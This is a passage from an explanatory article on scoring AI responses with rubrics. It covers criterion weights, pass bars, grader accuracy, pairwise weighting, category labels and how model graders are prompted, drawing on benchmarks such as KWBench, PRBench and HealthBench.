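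LifeSearch's score uses only the weights, but the model grader also sees the must-have label, with a note that such a criterion "must be satisfied" while a nice-to-have is a bonus. This is questionable because the note could make the grader stricter about must-haves, which would count importance in both the verdict and the weight. Whether a response meets a criterion doesn't depend on how much the criterion matters, so it is safer to hide the label from the grader.

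The weights noticeably change the scores. In each of the four graded reports that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the weighted score is well below the share of criteria met.

| Task | Criteria met | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two workflow tools | 14 of 18 (78%) | 60% |
| Finding research papers on winter wheat | 11 of 15 (73%) | 58% |
| Describing a software repository as of a set date | 14 of 26 (54%) | 42% |
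| Reviewing methods for indoor positioning | 14 of 18 (78%) | 62% |

In all four cases, the AI agents did better on low-weight criteria than on high-weight ones. The wheat report, for example, included a paper on the wrong kind of wheat. These cases show how an unweighted count can overstate a response's quality, but four hand-picked cases can't establish a general pattern.

The strictest meaning of "required" is a bar, which fails the whole response if it misses the criterion. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, uses one to test whether AI models notice what kind of problem they face at work. The benchmark has 223 tasks, most of them based on real incidents. Each rubric has five mandatory criteria, five good-to-have and five ideal. A response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is

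$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar{g} + 0.25\,\bar{i}$$

where $\bar{g}$ and $\bar{i}$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets.

One task shows why requiring some criteria can make sense. A manager needs a performance improvement plan for a gifted engineer whose behaviour has driven three colleagues to quit, and who once sued a former employer for wrongful termination. An ordinary plan might ask him to take part in code reviews or collect feedback from his team. He could then argue in court that his colleagues refused to cooperate or conspired against him. The mandatory criteria rule out such goals. Maloo reasons that one bad goal can compromise the entire document, so avoiding four of the five traps doesn't make a plan 80% safe.

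Every leading model that Maloo tested scored zero on this task. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, cleared the bar on 27.9% of tasks across the whole benchmark. On the tasks where it scored zero, it met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. Without a bar, those criteria would have given it a respectable partial score for work that missed the main problem. Opus 4.6 is an old model by late 2026, so these results are more useful for comparing scoring rules than for judging what AI can do now.

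### How a bar changes the order

Two more replies to the lending question show how a weighted score lets small merits make up for a serious omission. Response X takes account of the savings, supplies a message and keeps it short, but it doesn't offer an alternative or mention repayment terms. Response Y ignores the savings but does everything else. Neither has any of the flaws.

| Rule | X: meets A1, A2, A5 | Y: meets A2, A3, A4, A5 | Better response |
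|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 20/30 = 0.67 | 21/30 = 0.70 | Y |
| Weights, with a bar on A1 and A2 | 0.67 | fails | X |
| KWBench's formula | 0.65 | 0 | X |

Y loses 9 points for ignoring the savings but gains 10 for the smaller loan and the written terms. Setting a minimum score for the required criteria reverses the ranking.

Raising the weights could have the same effect, but only if each required criterion were worth more than all the optional ones together. In the lending rubric, the other positive criteria add up to 13 points, so A1 and A2 would each need at least 14. PRBench's scale stops at 10, and its rubrics average more than 17 criteria. An author using a scale like that has to state an absolute requirement as a separate rule.

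The last row of the table treats A3 and A4 as good-to-have and A5 as ideal. The word limit earns the full 0.25 because it is the only ideal criterion, while the offer of a smaller loan earns only 0.175, despite being in a more important tier, because two criteria split that tier's share. KWBench avoids this problem by having five criteria in every tier, and anyone who borrows its formula should do the same or adjust the shares.

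### When to use a bar

Weights alone suit a team that is comparing models or tracking one model's progress. If a new version starts to suggest smaller loans, its score rises even if it still leaves out the savings. If mentioning the savings were required, both versions would score zero and the improvement wouldn't show. Under Maloo's guidelines, a C-grade response is expected to fail one or two mandatory criteria, so mediocre work scores zero, the same as a blank response.

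Marking a criterion as required suits decisions about whether people can safely rely on a response. It works best when following a response that misses the criterion could harm someone, and when the response's other merits would make it more persuasive. By this standard, there is a stronger case for requiring a response to account for the user's savings than for requiring it to include the message. A user who gets no message will notice and ask again, but one who gets fluent advice that ignores their savings may follow it.

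If the rubric labels its required criteria, a team can postpone the choice by reporting both the ordinary score and the percentage of responses that meet all of those criteria. This seems better than giving failed responses a zero, because response Y keeps its 0.70 and is also counted as a failure.

A bar can also cover serious flaws. Of KWBench's mandatory criteria, 28% check that the response avoids a particular mistake, such as a harmful recommendation. A blank response would meet these criteria, but under a bar it isn't rewarded for that if at least one other mandatory criterion requires content.

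Maloo argues that the bar also separates the ability to notice the problem from the ability to carry out the work, because the top eight models' average scores on passed tasks all fall between 76.6% and 84.1%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the formula gives every passing response the same 40 points, which makes the scores look closer together. Without those points, the models earned between 61% and 74% of the points still available.

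### The cost of one grading error

If a grader wrongly decides that the reply doesn't supply a message, the response loses 8 of the 30 points when that criterion is only weighted, but fails when it is required.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. LifeSearch's model grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human verdict on 84.25% of 402 criteria. If a grader were that accurate on every criterion and its errors were independent, a response that truly meets two required criteria would pass 71% of the time ($0.8425^2 = 0.71$). With five required criteria, as in KWBench, this falls to 42%. A response that truly fails one of the five would pass only about 8% of the time. Grading errors would therefore mostly cause good responses to be rejected, rather than bad ones to pass.

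Real errors probably cluster on vaguely worded criteria, so these figures are only a rough guide. KWBench also uses a different grader, Gemini 3 Flash, with instructions to pass a criterion when the response covers the substance imperfectly. This should reduce wrongful failures but let more weak responses through. Maloo acknowledges that relying on a single grader is a limitation.

Running the same grader several times hardly improves accuracy. When Wang and colleagues took the majority verdict from three runs, accuracy rose from 84.25% to 84.33%, because the grader nearly always repeated its mistakes. It is better to have few required criteria, word them so that the verdict is obvious, and ask a person to check any response that fails just one of them.

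### How much a response keeps after a core failure

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* proposes a measure of how cheaply a response can miss something essential. **Failure score retention** is the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and doing everything else right:

$$\text{FSR} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

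Here $C$ is the set of core criteria, and the sum adds the absolute values of all the weights. The lending rubric has 30 positive points and 12 penalty points, so the sum is 42. If A1 and A2 are the core criteria, A2 has the smaller weight, 8 points, and a response that fails only A2 keeps $1 - 8/42 = 0.81$.

This is higher than the response's ordinary score of 22/30, or 0.73, because failure score retention gives credit for avoiding the two flaws and the ordinary formula doesn't.

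The measure averaged 0.95 across 60 rubrics written by human experts. A high value can simply mean that the rubric is long, since 20 equally weighted criteria also give exactly 0.95. The value also depends on who chooses the core. Adding the word limit to the lending core would raise it from 0.81 to 0.93 without any change to the rubric. The measure is most useful for comparing two sets of weights for the same criteria.

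A high enough pass mark can also make criteria required. No reply that misses A1 or A2 can score above 0.73, so a pass mark of 0.75 would fail any reply that misses either one. It would also fail response X, which meets both but does little else, because reaching 0.75 takes many of the optional criteria as well.

*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, combines a pass mark with a minimum score for each component. A task passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The 85% pass mark was high enough that few runs reached it with a component below 3, so removing the minimum raised the pass rate only from 31.72% to 32.06%, a difference of five runs. Raising the minimum to 4 lowered the pass rate to 28.78%. Lowering the pass mark to 75% had a far larger effect, increasing the pass rate to 53.86%.

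### Do experts put the weight in the right place?

The 60 rubrics come from a wider study of rubric faults in the same paper, half of them from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which sets technical tasks on a computer's command line. To check the weights, the researchers asked a panel of five to label each criterion essential or not. They then turned the votes into a content validity ratio, a measure that C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975:

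$$\text{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}$$

$N$ is the size of the panel and $n_i$ is the number of members who call criterion $i$ essential. For a panel of five, the ratio is 1 if all members call the criterion essential, 0.2 if three do, and -1 if none do. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the criteria's order by weight with their order by this ratio.

The average correlation was 0.195, so the experts' weights followed the panel's view only loosely. In 10 of 48 rubrics the correlation was negative, meaning the panel tended to rate heavier criteria as less essential. The correlation was undefined for the other 12 rubrics because the panel rated all the criteria within each one alike.

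GPT-5.5 simulated the entire panel. It read each task's instructions and invented five experts, each with a one-line description. For a task about emergency heart care, the experts included an ambulance service's medical director, a cardiologist and an auditor of clinical records. GPT-5.5 also supplied all the votes, so the five experts probably share most of its knowledge and blind spots, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between five real specialists.

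The result therefore shows that a model and the human authors sometimes disagree about importance, but not who is right. An experienced paramedic who has seen what happens when someone forgets a detail may weight it heavily, even if it looks trivial to an outsider. For this reason, the paper goes too far when it describes the 10 rubrics as weighting their criteria backwards. It also counts any correlation below zero, however slight, and five yes/no votes allow only six different ratios, so many criteria tie.

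A human check found fewer problems, though on different material. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that serve groups, annotators judged whether a response satisfying each rubric would be a good one, with nothing missing, no contradiction and no clearly misplaced weight. A majority accepted 96.7% of 60 rubrics. But the annotators were checking for several faults at once and only for clear ones, so they could easily have overlooked weights that were moderately wrong. It would be more informative to have specialists sort the criteria by importance without seeing the weights. Even one colleague's list would show which weights to re-examine.

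### Deriving weights from pairwise comparisons

Choosing exact weights for a long list of criteria is even harder than sorting them by importance, which is already hard. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model compare two criteria at a time. Given the user's prompt and the whole rubric, the model decides which criterion matters more for that prompt, or that neither does. It makes each comparison twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

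The answers fill a comparison matrix. If the model picks criterion $i$ over criterion $j$ in both orders, the entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ greater than 1, and the opposite entry $a_{ji}$ is $1/\alpha$. If the model picks neither, or its answer changes with the order, both entries are 1.

This example uses three of the lending criteria, with $\alpha$ set to 2. The model ranks the savings criterion above the message criterion in importance, and both above the word limit.

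| | Savings | Message | Word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Savings** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Message** | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Word limit** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector, a technique that the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977. One way to find it is to start with equal weights and refine them repeatedly. The rows add up to 5, 3.5 and 2, or 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19 of the total. The next step multiplies each entry in a row by the current weight of that column's criterion, adds up each row, and converts the sums to shares again, which gives 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. After a few more rounds the shares settle at 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. Being preferred to an important criterion therefore raises a criterion's weight more than being preferred to a trivial one.

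In symbols, the final weights satisfy

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where $A$ is the matrix and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which one more round of multiplication enlarges the settled weights. Here it is 3.054.

In the original rubric, these criteria have 9, 8 and 3 points, or shares of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The pairwise weights give the message a smaller share because the method records only that the savings were rated more important, not that the difference was small. The researchers set the size of the gap through their choice of $\alpha$. If the model had rated the savings and the message equally important, the shares would have been 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

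Separate comparisons can contradict each other. The model might rank the savings above the message, the message above the word limit, and the word limit above the savings. No set of weights can respect all three judgements. The consistency index measures the problem for $K$ criteria:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{K - 1}$$

The index is zero when the weights reproduce every comparison exactly. In the circular case, all three weights are equal and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.5, so the index is 0.25. In the sensible ordering above, it is 0.027 rather than zero because two successive steps of 2 imply that the savings are 4 times as important as the word limit, whereas the matrix allows only 2. The index tends to be larger for longer rubrics, so Yang, Pan and colleagues divide it by the average index for random matrices of the same size. If the result is above a set limit, the model repeats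 all the comparisons, given its earlier answers and reasons. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

The researchers tested the weights on six sets of response pairs in which the preferred response was known. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, and only the weights differed. The table shows how often the preferred response scored higher, with a tie counting as half.

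| Test set | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly by a model | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Pairwise weights beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Weights that the model assigned directly barely improved on equal ones, and did worse on two sets. The gain seems to come from comparing each pair of criteria separately. When the model compared all the pairs in a single request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights. Removing the consistency check had less effect overall. It made no difference on JudgeBench but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the hard chat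 set.

The advantage over more sophisticated weighting methods is small, at 0.2 to 1.3 points over the best of them on each test set. The researchers also chose $\alpha$ and the consistency limit separately for each set, which probably favors their method slightly. Still, on the four sets where they varied $\alpha$, the method's average stayed above that of the strongest alternative at every value they tried from 2 upwards. More importantly, they removed any weights that came with the rubrics, so the comparison includes no weights from human experts. It shows that this is a good way for a model to set weights, but not whether a model should set them at all.

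*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from more elaborate weighting once the criteria and verdicts were fixed. This conflicts with the table less than it might seem to, because even the paper's simplest method scored each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. The paper tested whether refined weights beat rough ones, not whether weights beat none. Together, the two papers suggest that rough weights capture much of the available gain, and that rubric authors should usually spend any extra time improving the criteria.

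Pairwise comparison has practical limits too. It produces only positive weights, so penalties need a separate method. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of criteria. A rubric with 17 criteria has 136 pairs, so showing the model each pair in both orders takes 272 requests. Yang, Pan and colleagues warn that a model may not know enough to judge importance in fields such as health care, and suggest adding comparisons from experts. An expert is unlikely to complete 136 comparisons. It would be more realistic to set the levels first, as PRBench does, and use pairwise comparison only for the few criteria whose level is in dispute.

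## Sorting criteria into categories

A weighted score shows how well a response did overall, but not what it did badly. To find that out, benchmark authors label each conversation by what the user needs, such as tax advice or help in an emergency, and each criterion by the quality it tests, such as accuracy or practical use.

### Labelling the conversations

The simplest label is the topic. PRBench has 13 topics in finance and 12 in law. It also records whether the user is an expert and what kind of decision they face. Akyürek and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of legal decision, including which claims to bring, how a case is likely to end and how to negotiate a deal. The lending conversation belongs with personal finance if sorted by topic, but with questions about taking on a risk for someone else, such as guaranteeing a friend's rent, if sorted by kind of decision.

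Some benchmarks also label how demanding a request is. *ResearchRubrics* rates each prompt on how many subjects it covers, how many reasoning steps depend on earlier ones, and how much the user leaves open. A request for advice on changing careers counts as very open because the user hasn't said what they want from a new job. Scores fell as dependent steps increased. Gemini's research agent averaged 71.9% on prompts with the fewest dependent steps and 66.1% on those with the most.

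HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking context, responding under uncertainty, global health, health data tasks, depth of response, and matching the user's level of expertise. These mostly describe how the assistant should behave, so a developer can't use them to see how well a model handles a subject such as mental health. To fill this gap, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a model screen all 5,000 conversations for *HealthBench-Psych*, and three clinicians reviewed its selection. The clinicians also reviewed some conversations the model had rejected, without knowing which they were.

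The sorting produced 610 conversations about mental health. GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on them, compared with a published 0.48 on the whole benchmark with the same grader. For that model, the total score was therefore a fair guide to performance on mental health, although the sorting was needed to establish this.

### PRBench's criterion categories

PRBench sorts its criteria into seven categories for finance and eight for law. The paper's text says the two fields share five categories but lists only four. Four shared categories would give the paper's total of 11 distinct categories.

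| Category | Field | A response does well if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Practical utility | both | gives concrete guidance, such as next steps or examples |
| Handling uncertainty | both | states its assumptions, asks clarifying questions or covers several scenarios |
| Supplemental insight | both | adds relevant points beyond the main question, such as exceptions |
| Instruction following | both | obeys the user's secondary instructions and suits their role and situation |
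| Financial accuracy | finance | gets facts, sums and financial principles right |
| Process transparency and auditability | finance | shows its working so that another professional can check it |
| Risk and regulatory disclosure | finance | describes the financial and compliance risks |
| Legal accuracy | law | finds the law that applies and states it correctly |
| Application of law to the facts | law | works out what that law means in the user's case |
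| Procedural correctness | law | respects deadlines, required formats and other official rules |
| Risk and ethical disclosure | law | flags its limits and avoids unsafe or misleading advice |

HealthBench uses five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. LifeSearch has seven, which Wang and colleagues explain with one invented example, a choice between two subscription plans. Stating that Plan A costs $20 a month falls under factual accuracy, naming the official pricing page as the source falls under evidence quality, and explaining why the lower fee suits a $25 budget falls under reasoning. Using the same example throughout is a good way to define categories because only the skill changes from one to the next.

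### Sorting the lending criteria

PRBench's categories fit most of the lending rubric, but not all of it.

| Label | Criterion: the response... | Points | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | takes account of the savings | +9 | risk disclosure *or* instruction following |
| A2 | supplies a draft message | +8 | instruction following |
| A3 | offers an alternative to lending the full sum | +5 | practical utility |
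| A4 | advises written repayment terms if they lend | +5 | practical utility |
| A5 | keeps the draft under 150 words | +3 | practical utility |
| N1 | states as certain that the brother will not repay | -8 | handling uncertainty |
| N2 | says relatives owe each other money | -4 | none fits well |

A1 fits two categories. It could belong under risk disclosure, because using up the emergency savings is a financial risk. It could also belong under instruction following, because PRBench's definition of that category in finance includes tailoring the answer to the user's personal situation.

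The category assigned to a criterion affects the category scores but not the total. For example, the response that discusses the savings, a smaller loan and written terms but leaves out the message scores 63% overall. If A1 counts as risk disclosure, the response scores 100% on risk disclosure and 0% on instruction following. If A1 counts as instruction following, the response scores 9 out of 17, or 53%, on instruction following, and the rubric no longer measures risk disclosure.

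It is usually better to choose one label for A1, because giving it both would count its 9 points twice and the categories would no longer add up to the total. Writing down the rule behind the choice helps everyone sort similar criteria the same way.

N2 doesn't clearly fit any of PRBench's categories because they are designed for professional questions. A rubric for personal advice probably needs a category for respecting the user's own values.

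### Combining the two sets of labels

Once the conversations and criteria are both labeled, the results form a table with a row for each kind of conversation and a column for each kind of criterion. The invented numbers below show how many positive criteria one assistant met.

| | Uses the user's facts | Practical help | Tone | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and family | 40 of 100 (40%) | 84 of 100 (84%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 156 of 240 (65%) |
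| Trouble at work | 72 of 90 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| All conversations | 112 of 190 (59%) | 144 of 200 (72%) | 38 of 50 (76%) | 294 of 440 (67%) |

The two row totals are nearly equal, and neither shows that the assistant ignores most of what users say about their finances. A developer who saw only the 67% would not know where to start. The 60% for tone at work is a weak figure because it comes from ten criteria, and a single changed verdict would move it by 10 points.

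Real category scores can reorder models similarly. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care and tested 18 models. The table shows four of the models, with the number of criteria in each category.

| Model | Overall | Accuracy (301) | Completeness (442) | Context awareness (162) | Communication (75) | Instruction following (41) |
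|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.627 | 0.694 | 0.639 | 0.610 | 0.664 | 0.754 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.574 | 0.654 | 0.528 | 0.674 | 0.765 | 0.684 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.498 | 0.577 | 0.430 | 0.519 | 0.835 | 0.690 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.416 | 0.506 | 0.366 | 0.339 | 0.710 | 0.819 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest total score of the 18 models, but GPT-6-Luna is best at communication and GPT-6.1-Sol is best at context awareness. The communication ranking has a correlation of only 0.33 with the overall ranking, and the instruction-following ranking only 0.18. The total mostly reflects accuracy and completeness, which account for 743 of the 1,022 criteria.

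### Criteria that many conversations share

Categories group criteria that test similar things. HealthBench also reuses 34 consensus criteria word for word across many conversations, though physicians wrote most of its criteria for a single conversation each. According to *RubricsTree* (2026), the consensus criteria cover behaviours on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as referring someone to emergency care. Ravichandran and colleagues report that 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have at least one positive consensus criterion.

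In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and graded its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. The rubrics for the overviews they graded had 35,028 conversation-specific criteria and 6,152 uses of consensus criteria.

One specific criterion requires the response to say that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. The verdict on it doesn't show how the model handles a question on blood pressure. A consensus criterion applies the same test each time, so its pass rate is easy to interpret. On 413 emergency questions, for instance, 94.9% of the overviews referred the user to care with appropriate urgency. A team can compare that rate between groups of conversations without worrying that one group had harsher criteria.

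But a criterion general enough for hundreds of conversations can miss a lot. Among criteria on accuracy and completeness, the overviews met 91% of the consensus ones but only 43% of the specific ones. One consensus criterion requires that a response contain no factual errors, and 93.4% of the overviews passed it. Physicians had also named particular false or harmful claims to watch for, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews that passed the criterion on factual errors, 28% made at least one of these claims.

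Part of the problem is how the criterion is written. It breaks the rules that a good criterion should be atomic and self-contained. The same criterion appears in eight of the 79 conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted, and one of their physician reviewers thought nobody could judge it.

Mixing the two kinds can also distort comparisons. The overviews scored 76.7% on accuracy and completeness for questions with two or three criteria, but 35.7% for questions with eight or more. Much of this gap may come from easier criteria rather than simpler questions, because consensus criteria made up 57% of the accuracy and completeness criteria in the first group and only 9% in the second. Reporting the two kinds separately is safer.

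### Building categories from the criteria up

Someone has to choose all these categories in advance. The alternative is to start with the criteria and group the ones that belong together. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues first identified the ability a response needs to meet each criterion. They then grouped similar abilities, and combined those groups into larger ones, to form a tree. One branch starts at risk and regulatory disclosure, narrows to international and domestic compliance, and then to rules against global tax avoidance.

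The tree revealed differences that the broad categories had hidden. In a cluster of legal criteria on corporate and international tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. In a similar finance cluster, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34 and the best model scored 0.76. These 2025 results are for models that are now well out of date, so they only illustrate the method.

These score differences need care even as an illustration. The researchers looked for clusters with large differences, and searching enough small groups will turn up some by chance. They also report the scores without saying how many criteria each cluster contains. The tax cluster also looks more like a topic than an ability. If its criteria come from a handful of tax conversations, one misunderstood prompt could lower a model's score on many of them at once.

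*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used clustering to turn specific criteria into reusable ones. It converted each criterion in HealthBench's health data theme into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that criteria with similar meanings had similar numbers. Software used the numbers to group the criteria, and experts corrected the groups. A criterion about preserving a patient's details and another about not inventing laboratory results were grouped together because both forbid unsupported claims.

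The result was 29 general criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments and found 95% of them right. Since not every criterion suits every prompt, a model picks the relevant ones each time. This makes grading new conversations much cheaper, but it has the same weakness as consensus criteria. A general rule against unsupported claims doesn't specify which claim about a particular drug is dangerous.

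### Where category scores mislead

Labels are less certain than they look in a table. When Hisada and colleagues had two language models sort their criteria again, the new labels matched the originals 75% of the time overall, but only 27% of the time for instruction following. After the second sorting, that category contained only formatting instructions, and the tested models met 97% of them. Gemma's lead in instruction following therefore depends heavily on who sorted the criteria. Conversation labels are no more certain. HealthBench's themes matched in only 40% to 50% of cases, and Flathers and colleagues' three clinicians reached no majority on the category of 65 of the 610 mental health conversations.

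Differences between categories are less reliable when the categories are small. LifeSearch has only nine tasks about everyday facts, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into differences there. Rao and Callison-Burch found that verdicts disagreed most often on criteria involving quantities, but the 36.7% rate came from 11 disagreements out of 30. Three fewer would have put it just below the rate for the next-highest category.

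Some categories consist mostly or entirely of penalties. In the lending rubric, handling uncertainty contains only N1, so there are no positive points to divide by and the basic score can't be calculated. PRBench has the same problem and compares categories with an adjusted score that counts up from the worst possible total. A simpler option is to report how often the flaw appears. Agnoli and colleagues do this for the false or harmful claims that physicians had named, which appeared in 22.2% of the 2,065 overviews whose rubrics listed any.

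It also matters what a percentage is a percentage of. The "failure rate" in *ResearchRubrics* is a category's average share of all the failures in a task:

$$F_c = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \frac{\text{failures in category } c \text{ on task } t}{\text{all failures on task } t}$$

Here $T_c$ is the set of tasks with at least one criterion in category $c$. If a response fails 6 of 12 criteria on implicit needs and both criteria on communication, implicit needs account for 75% of its failures, even though it met half of the implicit-needs criteria and none of the communication criteria. The paper takes communication's low share of failures, below or around 20%, as a sign that research agents communicate well, but it could equally mean that few criteria test communication.

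Grouping conversations can mislead in a similar way. Agnoli and colleagues sorted HealthBench's themes by how much harm a poor answer could do, and the overviews scored highest on the high-risk group, at 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for medium risk. But the high-risk group includes the emergency questions, where advice to seek care earns many of the points. Without the referral criteria, the high-risk score fell to 35.9%, below the 41.3% for medium risk.

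A category may test less than its name suggests. In PRBench's bank reserves rubric, the financial accuracy score depends mainly on stating the liquidity ratio formula, so a response could get other calculations wrong and still score well on it. In the study of AI Overviews, the accuracy score was 54.2%, but 89% of the lost points came from missing content and only 11% from stated errors, so the score doesn't mean that nearly half of what the overviews said was false. It helps to read a sample of the criteria behind a category score before quoting it.

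## Deciding whether a response meets each criterion

Akyürek and colleagues tested each of 20 models three times on all of PRBench. This required more than a million verdicts, far too many for experts to give by hand. Benchmarks of this size therefore rely on a model grader, and the accuracy of its verdicts limits the accuracy of their scores.

### One grading call

In a grading call, a program sends text to the model grader and gets back a short explanation and a verdict. An invented call for the lending conversation might contain the following.

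| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Judge the assistant's last response. Explain, then decide. |
| Conversation | The user's three messages and the assistant's earlier replies |
| Response | The assistant's reply to the third message |
| Criterion | States that lending $5,000 would use most of the user's emergency savings |
| Explanation (returned) | The reply warns that the loan would leave "almost no cushion", which conveys the point. |
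| Verdict (returned) | Met |

The grader should write its explanation before its verdict. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't have influenced it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study from Peking University and Tencent, uses a HealthBench grading prompt that puts the explanation first. The prompt also shows the grader each criterion's points. It is safer to hide these, as it is with LifeSearch's must-have label.

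Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software, Autorubric, requires the grading model to give one or two sentences of evidence with every verdict. A person checking the verdicts can then see when the model overlooked a sentence or misread the criterion. The researchers warn, however, that a model can make up a justification after the fact, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model used that reasoning to reach its verdict.

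Autorubric also allows a third verdict, "cannot assess", for when the grader lacks the information to decide. The benchmark's designer can leave such a criterion out of the score or count it as unmet or partly met. Many of these verdicts usually mean the criteria aren't self-contained.

The grader also needs to know how literally to read a criterion. The reply in the example never uses the words "emergency savings", and a strict grader could fail it for that. When Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews, they counted a criterion as met if the response paraphrased or implied it. That seems right for most advice, but the instructions should include this rule, because otherwise graders will differ on what counts as meeting a criterion.

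Some criteria don't need a language model. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software for criteria such as word counts and formats, and a model grader for the rest. A program can count the words in the message to the brother without error, but something still has to work out where the message begins and ends.

### Two instructions that prevent common errors

The first instruction concerns negative criteria, such as N1 in the lending rubric, which penalises stating as certain that the brother will not repay. A grader that takes "met" to mean "did well" will mark N1 as met for a careful reply, which then loses 8 points, and as not met for a reply that claims certainty, which then loses none. If the grader makes both mistakes, the gap between the two scores shifts by 16 points in a rubric where a reply can earn at most 30.

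Under the HealthBench prompt in the Peking University and Tencent study, the grader should mark a criterion describing bad behaviour as met only if the assistant behaved that way.

The second instruction in the grader's prompt is that a response can meet a criterion's core requirement without mentioning every example. If a criterion requires "an alternative to lending the full sum, such as a smaller loan or help finding the money elsewhere", a reply that suggests only a smaller loan should pass.

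The prompt applies this rule to "such as", "for example" and "including", but applying it to "including" is risky. If a criterion requires the response to "explain the risks of lending, including the loss of the emergency savings", its author almost certainly wants that loss mentioned, but under the rule a response could pass without mentioning it. It is safer to avoid "including" in criteria and to put anything essential in its own criterion.

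### One criterion per call, or the whole list at once

A grader can judge one criterion per call or the whole rubric in a single call. The single call is much cheaper. Suppose the instructions take 300 words, the conversation and response take 1,500, and the rubric has 18 criteria of 25 words each. A single call sends the grader 2,250 words, while 18 separate calls send it 32,850, almost 15 times as many. The difference in price is smaller, because model providers often charge less for text that repeats from call to call. The separate calls can also run at the same time, so they needn't take much longer.

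In a single call, the verdict on one criterion may depend on which others are in the list. The Peking University and Tencent researchers call this rubric interference in their August 2026 study. They had four openly available models grade the same HealthBench responses both ways, with at most 10 criteria per conversation. They then compared the two sets of verdicts with each other, and each set with GPT-4.1's verdicts.

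| Grader | Same verdict both ways | Conversations with no verdict changed | Agreement with GPT-4.1, separate calls | Agreement with GPT-4.1, single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 8% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% | 83.0% | 81.5% |

Random variation explains little of this, since every model gave the same result at least 98% of the time when it repeated an evaluation. The two columns describe much the same problem, even though the second looks worse. If a grader gives the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria and changes are independent, only about 30% of ten-criterion lists will have no changed verdicts. The percentages are rough. The researchers kept a tenth of their 500 HealthBench conversations for testing, so the second column is probably based on about 50.

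Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones can also change a grader's ratings. On science questions where graders rated each criterion from 0 to 4, Qwen3-14B kept every rating for a response only 26% of the time when the criteria changed order. Qwen3-32B kept every rating only 20% of the time when the list also included criteria from unrelated conversations. Ratings on a five-level scale shift more easily than yes/no verdicts, so these figures overstate the problem for a yes/no rubric.

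One plausible cause is that the grader writes its analyses one after another and draws on earlier ones. In ten examples, the researchers measured Qwen3-14B's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of text influences the next word. While the model analysed the second criterion, about 17% of its attention went to its analysis of the first.

Interference makes verdicts inconsistent, but separate calls aren't necessarily more accurate. The last two columns of the table are close. The two smaller models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw the whole list, and the two larger ones when they saw one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 is itself a model, so agreeing with it is weak evidence of being right. The researchers acknowledge that seeing related criteria together may sometimes help a grader.

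*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared both methods with expert scores. It includes two tests with itemised scoring. One has 48 long answers about biology, each with a list of 1 to 22 items and scores from three biologists with doctorates. The other has 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA online, which biologists scored from 0 to 6. The table gives the average difference between the model's total and the experts' total, as a percentage of the scale.

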